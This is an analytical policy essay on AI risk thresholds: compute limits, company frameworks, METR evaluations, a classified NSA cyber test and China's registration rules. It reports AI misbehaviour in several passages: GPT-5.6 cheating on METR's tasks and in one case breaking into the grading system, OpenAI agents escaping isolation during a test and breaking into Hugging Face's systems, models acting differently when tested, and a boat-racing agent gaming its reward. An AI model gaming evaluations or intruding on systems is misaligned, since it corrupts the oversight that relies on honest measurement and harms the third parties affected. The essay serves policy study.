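METR did not consider any of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under the usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, the estimate rises to nearly seven working weeks.

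The estimates can move this far because METR has few long tasks. As of January, 31 of its 228 tasks took a skilled person eight hours or more. If β is 0.6, a model that solves 60 percent of the 16-hour tasks has an estimated time horizon of about 31 hours, while one that solves 80 percent has an estimated time horizon of about 160 hours. Scoring a few tasks differently can therefore multiply the result, and the model's cheating affected several of the long tasks.

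If a law had restricted any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week, it would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule. If METR had left out the cheating, the model would have been well over the threshold, though the data would also have been compatible with 13 hours. A cautious legislature might have used the upper end of the interval instead of the best estimate, but under the usual rule that is 40 hours, exactly at the threshold.

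The law would have had to specify how to score cheating, and neither way is obviously right. If officials want to know how much work a model can do honestly, cheating should count as failure. But someone worried about cyberattacks would not be reassured by a low score if the model got it by breaking into the grading system. Counting cheating as failure also means that a model scores lower if its developer doesn't remove its tendency to cheat. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so whoever writes them has some influence over the score. The highest of METR's three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the EU expects estimates of training compute to be accurate to within 30 percent.

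METR concluded from other test scores shared by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That seems a fair reading, but OpenAI supplied part of the evidence about its own model, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, and also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

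### Tests without enough hard questions

A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails part of the test. Once Astra had answered every item on ExploitBench correctly, the test could no longer distinguish a very good attacker from an extraordinary one. OpenAI's replacement rests on firmer evidence but has only 20 items. If a model solved 10 of them, its true success rate on problems of that kind could plausibly be from about 27 to 73 percent.

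Harder tests take a lot of expert time to prepare. METR measures a task by how long people take to complete it, so having one expert attempt each of 30 40-hour tasks once would take 1,200 hours. The next model may be released before that work is finished.

Anthropic had the same trouble with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, though its policy required one only if the model crossed the threshold. This is a good way to handle a test whose results are no longer clear, as long as the extra work is a small burden on the company.

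### Novices in a real laboratory

Even a hard written test may be a poor guide to what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

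Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial of the much stronger models of 2026.

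The result does count against treating high scores on biology questions as proof that a model can turn a novice into a weapon maker. Scott would probably have said that the novices lacked mētis, or practical know-how. A model can explain how to keep a cell culture alive, but a novice still has to learn to do it.

Companies' own trials have been less realistic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic among seven leading developers had run one by July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some of them with help from a Claude model without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Writing a good plan is some way short of being able to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, which is the ability CB-1 covers.

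Cyber tests have much less of this problem, because an attack that works on a current browser in a test also works on that browser elsewhere. The two unknown flaws that Astra found in V8 were real, and OpenAI had to report them to V8's maintainers. A rating for cyber abilities is therefore probably more reliable than one for biology. In either field, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use.

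### Thresholds that their authors can change

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some revisions were housekeeping or strengthened oversight, such as one in April that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review. Others changed the thresholds or what follows from them:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, and no longer to stronger safeguards automatically |
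| May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the unconditional commitment to pause |
| May 2026 | New definition for novel weapons |
| July 2026 | New definition for automated research |

The most important change came in February, with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 and its successors promise a delay mainly in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic has to catch up with them. In all other cases,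 Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Many people outside the company accept that argument about AI policy in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Both seem right. The new text is more candid, but the company dropped the old commitment once it began to expect that keeping it might put it at a disadvantage.

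The May revision is harder to judge from outside. In March 2025 Anthropic had introduced a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since 26 May 2026 a model has had to be able to replace a scarce specialist to cross it. Anthropic said in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. It called this judgement much less clear than the one about known weapons. A model that significantly helps a well-funded team seems closer to the 2025 wording than to the present one, though the older threshold might not have applied either, because the two definitions concern slightly different groups.

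Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it worries about. That may be true, since a shortage of specialists could well be what holds such programmes back. But outsiders have little way to tell whether a company has improved a definition or just made it more convenient for itself when that company also runs the tests and sells the model.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the automated research threshold crossed if AI progress stayed at its usual pace, even if its staff estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

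When computer makers wanted a higher MTOPS limit in 2001, they had to request it from the government in writing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's framework, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes every version with a list of changes. California's SB 53 holds large developers to whatever framework they publish, so a company that changes a threshold and then respects the new one has complied.

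### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. GPT-5.6 Sol had done much the same in METR's own tests a few weeks earlier, but the only effect there was to spoil a measurement.

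OpenAI's threshold for cyber abilities did not cover the July break-in. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before deployment, and only a model rated Critical also needs them during development. The agents were running in an internal test, and no OpenAI model had a Critical rating at the time. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Astra became the first Critical model in September, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in.

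The framework also concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in caused far less harm than that, but it was still a crime-like intrusion into another company's computers, and it happened at a stage for which the rating imposed no conditions.

Safeguards that might have prevented the accident already existed. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products used at the time and believes they would have stopped the agents. If so, the rating required safeguards in the wrong place, at least for this kind of accident. Testers have a practical reason to leave them out, since a model that refuses to attack anything won't show how well it can attack. But this means that, early in its life, a model may be most dangerous while its dangerous capabilities are being tested.

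OpenAI then went further than its framework's High level required by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It restarted its largest paused run only on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and the early evidence about Astra together as reasons for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI also built a simulated test based on the incident, placing tempting targets near very hard tasks. It reports that, without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

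Anthropic's policy would not have covered a similar break-in any better, because it has no threshold for cyber abilities. Its closest category is sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. After models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but this did not put any model in a new category.

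A compute threshold has an advantage here because officials can require precautions before a training run begins. A capability threshold could do the same if companies applied it to the capabilities they expect a model to have. Another remedy is to stop tying assessments to releases. METR tried assessing the risks at whole companies, including their internal agents, and considers regular assessments of this kind much more promising than judging a single model at its public release. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, already cover some models that it uses only internally.

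### Restrictions in practice

Despite these faults, capability thresholds catch things that a count of operations misses. Anthropic treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model for routine work, as having crossed CB-1. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' training compute, so outsiders can't check which legal compute thresholds Haiku 5.5 would meet. But small models are the most likely to fall below them, which was Newsom's worry about SB 1047. Capability tests also pick up what a model gains from tools or more time to think, which a training compute total leaves out.

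The ratings have also had consequences. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development in August, when it still could not say whether the model had reached the Critical level. It expects the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including some that has nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when customers use Astra through the API, the interface for other companies' software, a task stops if the monitor flags it. Biologists who use Opus 5.5 lose some help with legitimate research because of a threshold that Anthropic believes the model has not crossed. The thresholds contain words such as "many" and "significantly", which are vague enough that companies wanting only to stay below the thresholds could easily have done so.

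Both companies could be cautious in these cases without losing much. Astra's delay lasted weeks, and they went on to sell the models with restrictions. No company has had to give up a model for good because of its own threshold, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do. A government that ran the tests itself, as the United States has begun to do in secret for some models, would not have the same commercial reason to interpret a definition generously. It would still have to find tasks that the next model cannot do, and decide how to score tasks on which the model cheats.

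## The classified American test for covered frontier models

In June 2026 the American government began building a capability test for models that could help carry out serious cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a published threshold of 10^26 operations, which any developer could check against its own records. The NSA's threshold is classified, so a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model exceeds it.

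### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser.

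The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model.

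The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory. A later draft had a 90-day access period, and Trump refused to sign it in May, hours before the planned ceremony. The forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

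Companies can refuse access but not the classification, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could own a covered model without knowing it. The order attaches no penalty to the label, and on paper the stage after classification is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this screening could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part.

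### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The administration restricted two companies' models before the test was due. Claude Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both, and the public lost access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Such a ban could have ended access for everyone if Anthropic could not reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones. Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so checking for an American address might not have been enough.

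The government therefore relied on export law rather than the order Trump had signed ten days earlier. The benchmark was not due for another seven weeks, so Fable 5 can hardly have crossed a finished threshold. The Congressional Research Service mentions the model's advanced cyber capabilities, but no score that led to the suspension.

Export law is hard to apply to a model that people use over the internet, because the user receives text while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power exported nothing to the customer, and similar reasoning would seem to cover a chatbot. The department may have used another part of the rules, which lets it restrict some services that Americans provide to foreign military and intelligence users.

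The suspension also affected the government. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that some NSA staff could no longer use the model.

Two days later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, the series that includes GPT-5.6 Sol. It had planned a general release, but at the government's request it first released the series to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as entities the government had vetted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The restriction had lasted 12 days. As far as outsiders know, the government only requested it, without issuing a legal order or applying a threshold.

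The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these steps add up to licensing in practice, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible but hard to prove, since OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a paper asking for mandatory government tests of the most powerful models before release. Still, the company changed its launch because of the request and waited for approval, as it would have under a licence.

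Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the export controls, but the government published no criterion that would rule out that possibility.

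### After the 1 August deadline

The agencies finished the framework on time, according to a White House official cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House announced this on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Companies were due to be briefed the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand.

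Later in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process had been productive. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they participated, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

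The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.) As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the threshold or a list of covered models.

Later announcements did not change the test. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order imposes no duties on companies, though it gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. On the same day the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits.

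A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could change more. Trump set it up on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its chairman, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

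### What secrecy protects

Keeping test questions secret is an old and sensible defence against gaming. A model that has seen the answers in training gets a high score without having the ability, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to fail them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which produces training data and tests, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need tests that no model has seen. Another reason to keep a cyber benchmark secret is that it may contain unfixed software flaws.

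But a government can publish the rule and still keep the test questions secret. The Internal Revenue Service gives American tax returns a secret score that helps it decide which ones to audit. The tax code is public, so taxpayers can work out what they owe without knowing how the score is calculated. The NSA could likewise publish a description of the abilities it tests, the level that makes a model covered, and a few retired questions, while keeping the questions still in use classified.

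Hiding the threshold provides some extra protection. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall about 1 percent below a published limit on chip performance, which it could not have done if the limit had been secret. A developer that wanted to avoid the covered label would not know how much to weaken its model, and might weaken it far more than necessary.

This protection wears away with use, because each answer from the government reveals something about the threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, a developer can estimate its own model's score, and it may submit as many versions as it likes. If it always submits a version in the middle of the range that remains possible, each yes or no halves that range. After n answers the width is

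100 / 2^n

so seven answers would locate the threshold to within a point. Real estimates would be noisier, and the NSA could refuse repeated requests. But a company that regularly submits models will learn roughly where the line is, while a newcomer starts with no information.

The large companies already had a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that they had read the rules, open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. A small developer cannot easily decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing what it involves. It also cannot plan a release schedule without knowing whether its model is covered. With a compute threshold, it would know this before training began.

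Secrecy also makes the test hard to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Test results can mislead when a model answers every question correctly, as Astra did on one public cyber test, or cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA handles these problems well.

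The NSA also has a stake in the result. It uses these models and has said it wants more of them, and a covered label leads to a request for access. The federation suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for funding. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners. Outside assessors with security clearances would improve the test without exposing the questions, but developers still could not plan for it.

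Even when officials publish a conclusion, the public may have to take it on trust. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said there was no immediate, widespread threat but did not identify the cryptography, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Naming a weak system might have helped attackers, so it was reasonable not to identify it.

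Under the 2026 order, the NSA can examine a developer's model in detail, but the developer cannot read the rule used to classify it. Scott's officials also made society legible to the state, though the people they measured could usually learn the measure. For example, a government that imposed the metre had to tell everyone how long it was.

### Abilities outside the cyber benchmark

Under the order, only cyber capability can make a model covered. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. This matters most for specialized models such as Evo 2, the DNA model that the state laws also don't cover. General-purpose models tend to improve at biology and programming together, so a cyber test will probably catch many of the strongest ones. It could still rank them in the wrong order, since a model can improve at biology without improving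 at finding software flaws.

The government has other tests. NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both beneficial and harmful uses. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 percent correctly. Even when models recognized that a question could be dangerous, they usually answered it. Results like these are useful for judging safeguards, but under the order they are not used to decide which models are covered.

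A capability benchmark is also a poor guide to what a model will do without being asked. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk. Filling in a web form takes no advanced hacking ability. The July break-in at Hugging Face did require considerable hacking ability, but OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test, whereas under the framework the government gets access shortly before a release.

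Officials have treated such behaviour as a separate problem. In October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. This guidance, unlike the benchmark, is public. The practices include confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

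The Super Intelligence Force may broaden the government's focus beyond cybersecurity. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the force used its first meeting to ask the President's science advisers to examine biosecurity and the control of models as well as cybersecurity.

### Licensing proposals from 2023

Three years earlier, several people had proposed licensing advanced models openly. Markus Anderljung and colleagues did so in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), and Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework that September. China had introduced a compulsory registration system the month before. Each draws its line around something different:

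| Scheme | What places a model or service inside | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | The director of the NSA |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Capabilities that could pose severe risks to public safety | A regulator applying public safety standards |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | A sophisticated general-purpose model such as GPT-4, or use in high-risk situations such as facial recognition | An independent oversight body |
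| China's registration system | A public service that can shape opinion or mobilize people | The Cyberspace Administration of China |

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give regulators powers to enforce compliance, possibly including licensing. Their category closely matches the actual concern, but a regulator would need tests or a proxy such as training compute to apply it. Some of the group worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models would have been among the first to need a licence. The group acknowledged that licensing could slow innovation and entrench large companies.

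The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard replied that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to build and use the strongest models. That objection is weaker if only a handful of very expensive models need a licence and officials keep it that way as training gets cheaper.

GPT-4 was a clear example of a "sophisticated" model when Blumenthal and Hawley cited it in 2023, but its scale would have been a poor fixed limit because dozens of models soon matched it. The senators' proposed oversight body would have had to reinterpret "sophisticated" as the field advanced. To get a licence, companies would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. The framework also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, which suggests the senators saw how valuable influence over its decisions would be.

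Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee led by the same two senators for an agency that would license AI above some level of capability. When OpenAI asked for mandatory testing in 2026, The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed the request to both safety and business interests. It noted that such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. Both motives can be real, since a developer may sincerely want its competitors to take the same tests and also be better able to pay for them.

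Congress passed neither scheme. If courts decided that models or their outputs count as speech, an American licensing law might have to satisfy the constitutional limits on licensing speech. When the Supreme Court reviewed Maryland's film licensing law, it required prompt decisions, quick access to a court, and a burden of proof on the censor. The voluntary framework avoids those limits as long as it is voluntary in practice.

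### China's registration of generative AI services

China's rules took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". In practice this covers most public chatbots. The rules don't cover research or internal use, so a company needs no approval for a model it uses only in its own laboratory, even if that model is far more capable than a popular chatbot that does need approval.

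The rules mainly aim to control what models say, though they also cover privacy, copyright and discrimination. A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical requirements. A provider compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them, and must get acceptable answers to 90 percent. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The last requirement prevents a provider from meeting the others with a model that refuses everything.

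By the end of March 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services. In 2024, the Commerce Department expected its proposed reporting rule for very large training runs to apply to at most about 15 companies. The Chinese category is much larger because it depends on who can use a service, and offering a chatbot to the public costs far less than training a frontier model.

The government gains the most from this line, since it can review a service before the public uses it. Companies with registered models also gain, because a business that builds an app on one of those models faces a simpler local procedure. This gives small firms a reason to become customers of Alibaba or Baidu instead of training their own models.

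Publishing the standard did not make the process fully predictable. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also putting their own questions to companies' models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one AI company said the company failed the first time and got no clear explanation. It asked other companies what they had done, made adjustments partly by guesswork, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

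## What the cases share and where the comparison with high modernism fails

In each of the nine main cases, a measured level stands in for a danger that officials cannot measure directly. In the table below, a failure counts as observed if somebody has documented it in practice, whether or not it caused harm.

| Case | Measure | Stands for | Who supplies the figure | Who gains from a low reading | Who revises the level | Failure observed | Failure only predicted |
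|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports, 1990s to 2006 | Speed of one machine (MTOPS) | Military usefulness | Manufacturers | Exporters and their buyers | The President, with waiting periods set by Congress | Drift, omission | None |
| EU AI Act | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Capabilities that match the most advanced models | Providers | Providers | The European Commission | Drift, omission | Gaming |
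| American state laws | Training compute (10^26 FLOP) and revenue | Catastrophic risk, and ability to comply | Developers | Developers | State legislatures | Omission | Drift, gaming |
| Chip exports to China | Speed, density and memory bandwidth | Usefulness for advanced AI | Chip makers | Chip makers and Chinese buyers | The Commerce Department | Drift, gaming, omission | None |
| Rented computing | Combined speed of the chips a listed company can use | Ability to train large models | Data-centre operators | Operators and their customers | The Commerce Department | None yet | Drift, gaming |
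| Chip registries | Identity, owner and location of chips | Who can use them | Owners, with outside checks | Smugglers, and owners with chips to hide | Owners, who report each change | None (no full registry exists) | Gaming, omission |
| International caps | Training compute | Risk of superintelligence | Developers, with inspectors | Anyone who wants to keep training | In MIRI's draft, a technical body, with American and Chinese approval | None (no cap exists) | All four |
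| Company frameworks | Test results and judgement | Ability to cause severe harm | The company | The company | The company | Drift, omission | Gaming |
| Classified cyber test | Cyber capability | Danger to critical systems | The NSA | Developers | The NSA | Unknown to outsiders | Omission |

In six of the nine cases, whoever supplies the figure gains if it is low, whereas Beckmann's assistants had no stake in how many trees they found. The exceptions are the registries, the caps and the classified test, though even there owners and developers would supply part of the information. The evidence in the table is thin, because only five cases have a record of failure that outsiders can study. The other four are too new, too secret or not yet implemented.

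### Drift, gaming, omission and remaking

Drift happens when a threshold stays fixed while the world changes, and it would happen even if no company knew about the rule. The MTOPS limits are the clearest example. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the government raised the limit from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS within about ten years.

Gaming happens when people change what they do to fit the number. Nvidia's A800, an A100 with slower links, is the clearest case.

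Omission means the danger lies outside what officials measure, so even an accurate figure misses it from the first day. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best example on record. OpenAI's rating for its models required safeguards before release, but its agents broke in during an internal test.

Remaking means reshaping an industry to make it easier to measure. None of the nine cases shows this fully. MIRI's draft treaty comes closest, since it would move small owners' chips to large monitored sites and allow only listed techniques in large training runs. Scott describes a similar arrangement in poultry farming, where a corporation supplies chicks and feed to farmers who must build to its specifications, and one specialist can then inspect a hundred farms.

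Remaking is harder to notice than the other failures because the figures become more accurate as it goes on. After foresters replanted with spruce of a single age, their tables matched the forest better than before, and an auditor who checked only the count would have found nothing wrong.

Several of these failures can occur in a single case. With the H20, Nvidia designed a chip to get around the rule (gaming), the rule did not limit memory bandwidth (omission), and reasoning models were on the rise (drift). Correcting only one of these problems would have left the other two.

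A proxy need not fail. In another of Scott's examples, Bugis sea captains in Indonesia predict the tides partly from the monsoon season. They ignore the moon's declination, its angle north or south of the equator, which an astronomer would want to know. The monsoon works as a proxy because it is directly related to the declination and because forecasts don't affect the moon. Training compute is not directly related to what it stands in for, and developers can change their behavior in response to a cap.

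### Governance misspecification

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock discuss some of the same problems in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI. They borrow their term from AI safety research, where "specification" means defining a system's purpose so that it does what its designers want. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would earn them by finishing the course quickly. The agent instead scored more by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, while it hit other boats and occasionally caught fire.

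On their account, a law is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails. It may be overinclusive, covering conduct unrelated to its purpose, or underinclusive, missing conduct it was meant to cover. Some of both is tolerable. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

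Their account of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how a single definition can defeat a law. Record companies and equipment makers had argued for years over whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress allowed the copying but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. It expected digital audio tape to become the standard format, so it wrote elaborate rules for devices that could copy a "digital musical recording". But the definition excluded recordings on any object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive.

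Digital tape never caught on. The recording industry then sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that took its files from a computer's hard drive. A federal appeals court held that the act did not apply to the Rio because the player could not copy a "digital musical recording" as Congress had defined one. The court conceded that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", because any device could avoid the law by passing the music through a computer first.

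The exclusion had been in the text from the beginning, but it became fatal only when people began to keep their music on computers. Similarly, the European threshold never counted inference compute, and this omission began to matter later, with reasoning models.

Winter and Bullock advise drafters to avoid proxies where they can, as the Sherman Antitrust Act does by simply making combinations in restraint of trade illegal. Where a proxy is unavoidable, they advise drafters to identify it as one and write the rule's purpose into the text. Officials should then check regularly that the proxy still serves that purpose, and have the power to change it quickly.

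They admit that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. In the music case, a purpose clause would have had to overcome a definition that expressly excluded computers. Regular review has somewhat better support. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite a survey in which all the American agencies said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time, though the agencies were assessing their own work. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when the interval was fixed.

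Winter and Bullock predict that any compute threshold will soon become both underinclusive, because capable models will appear below it, and overinclusive, because falling prices will bring more developers above it. The first prediction is well supported. The second needs qualifying because, as Heim and Koessler point out, cheaper chips let more people build a model above the threshold but don't make that model less risky. A rule that covers 200 companies instead of ten may be very expensive to run, but it is overinclusive only if the models it covers have become harmless, for example because defences have improved.

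Misspecification also leaves out remaking, in which the proxy fits the world better and better. For that one needs Scott.

### The test against Scott's four elements

The first of Scott's elements, the simplifications themselves, is easy to find in these cases. A training total is static, and a data centre's combined TPP is an aggregate. The choice of compute also fits fairly well with a remark Scott quotes from the historian Theodore Porter, about the "strong incentive to prefer precise and standardizable measures to highly accurate ones".

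The cases also show pressure to extend control whenever a measure leaves a gap. In 2022 American officials began with two figures from a chip's data sheet. Four years later their rules also covered the chip's area, its memory bandwidth, the data centre that houses it, the customer who rents it and sometimes that customer's client. Congress may soon add the chip's location. Each step closed a gap that somebody was using or plausibly could use, so there was never an obvious point to stop.

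Beyond this, the comparison weakens. Most of the thresholds lead to reports, tests and safety plans, and officials use them without redesigning anything. Officials also did not have to reshape the chip industry before they could monitor it, because it was already standardized and concentrated. This fits Scott's view that large-scale capitalism is just as much a force for uniformity as the state, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay".

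The regulated companies are hardly a prostrate civil society either. Scott thought that high-modernist plans could even spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. Nvidia can design around a limit, lobby against it and put its case to the Senate. But Nvidia doesn't speak for the people a misused model might harm, and they are much less organized. Negotiation with the companies may therefore leave a rule too weak to protect anyone else.

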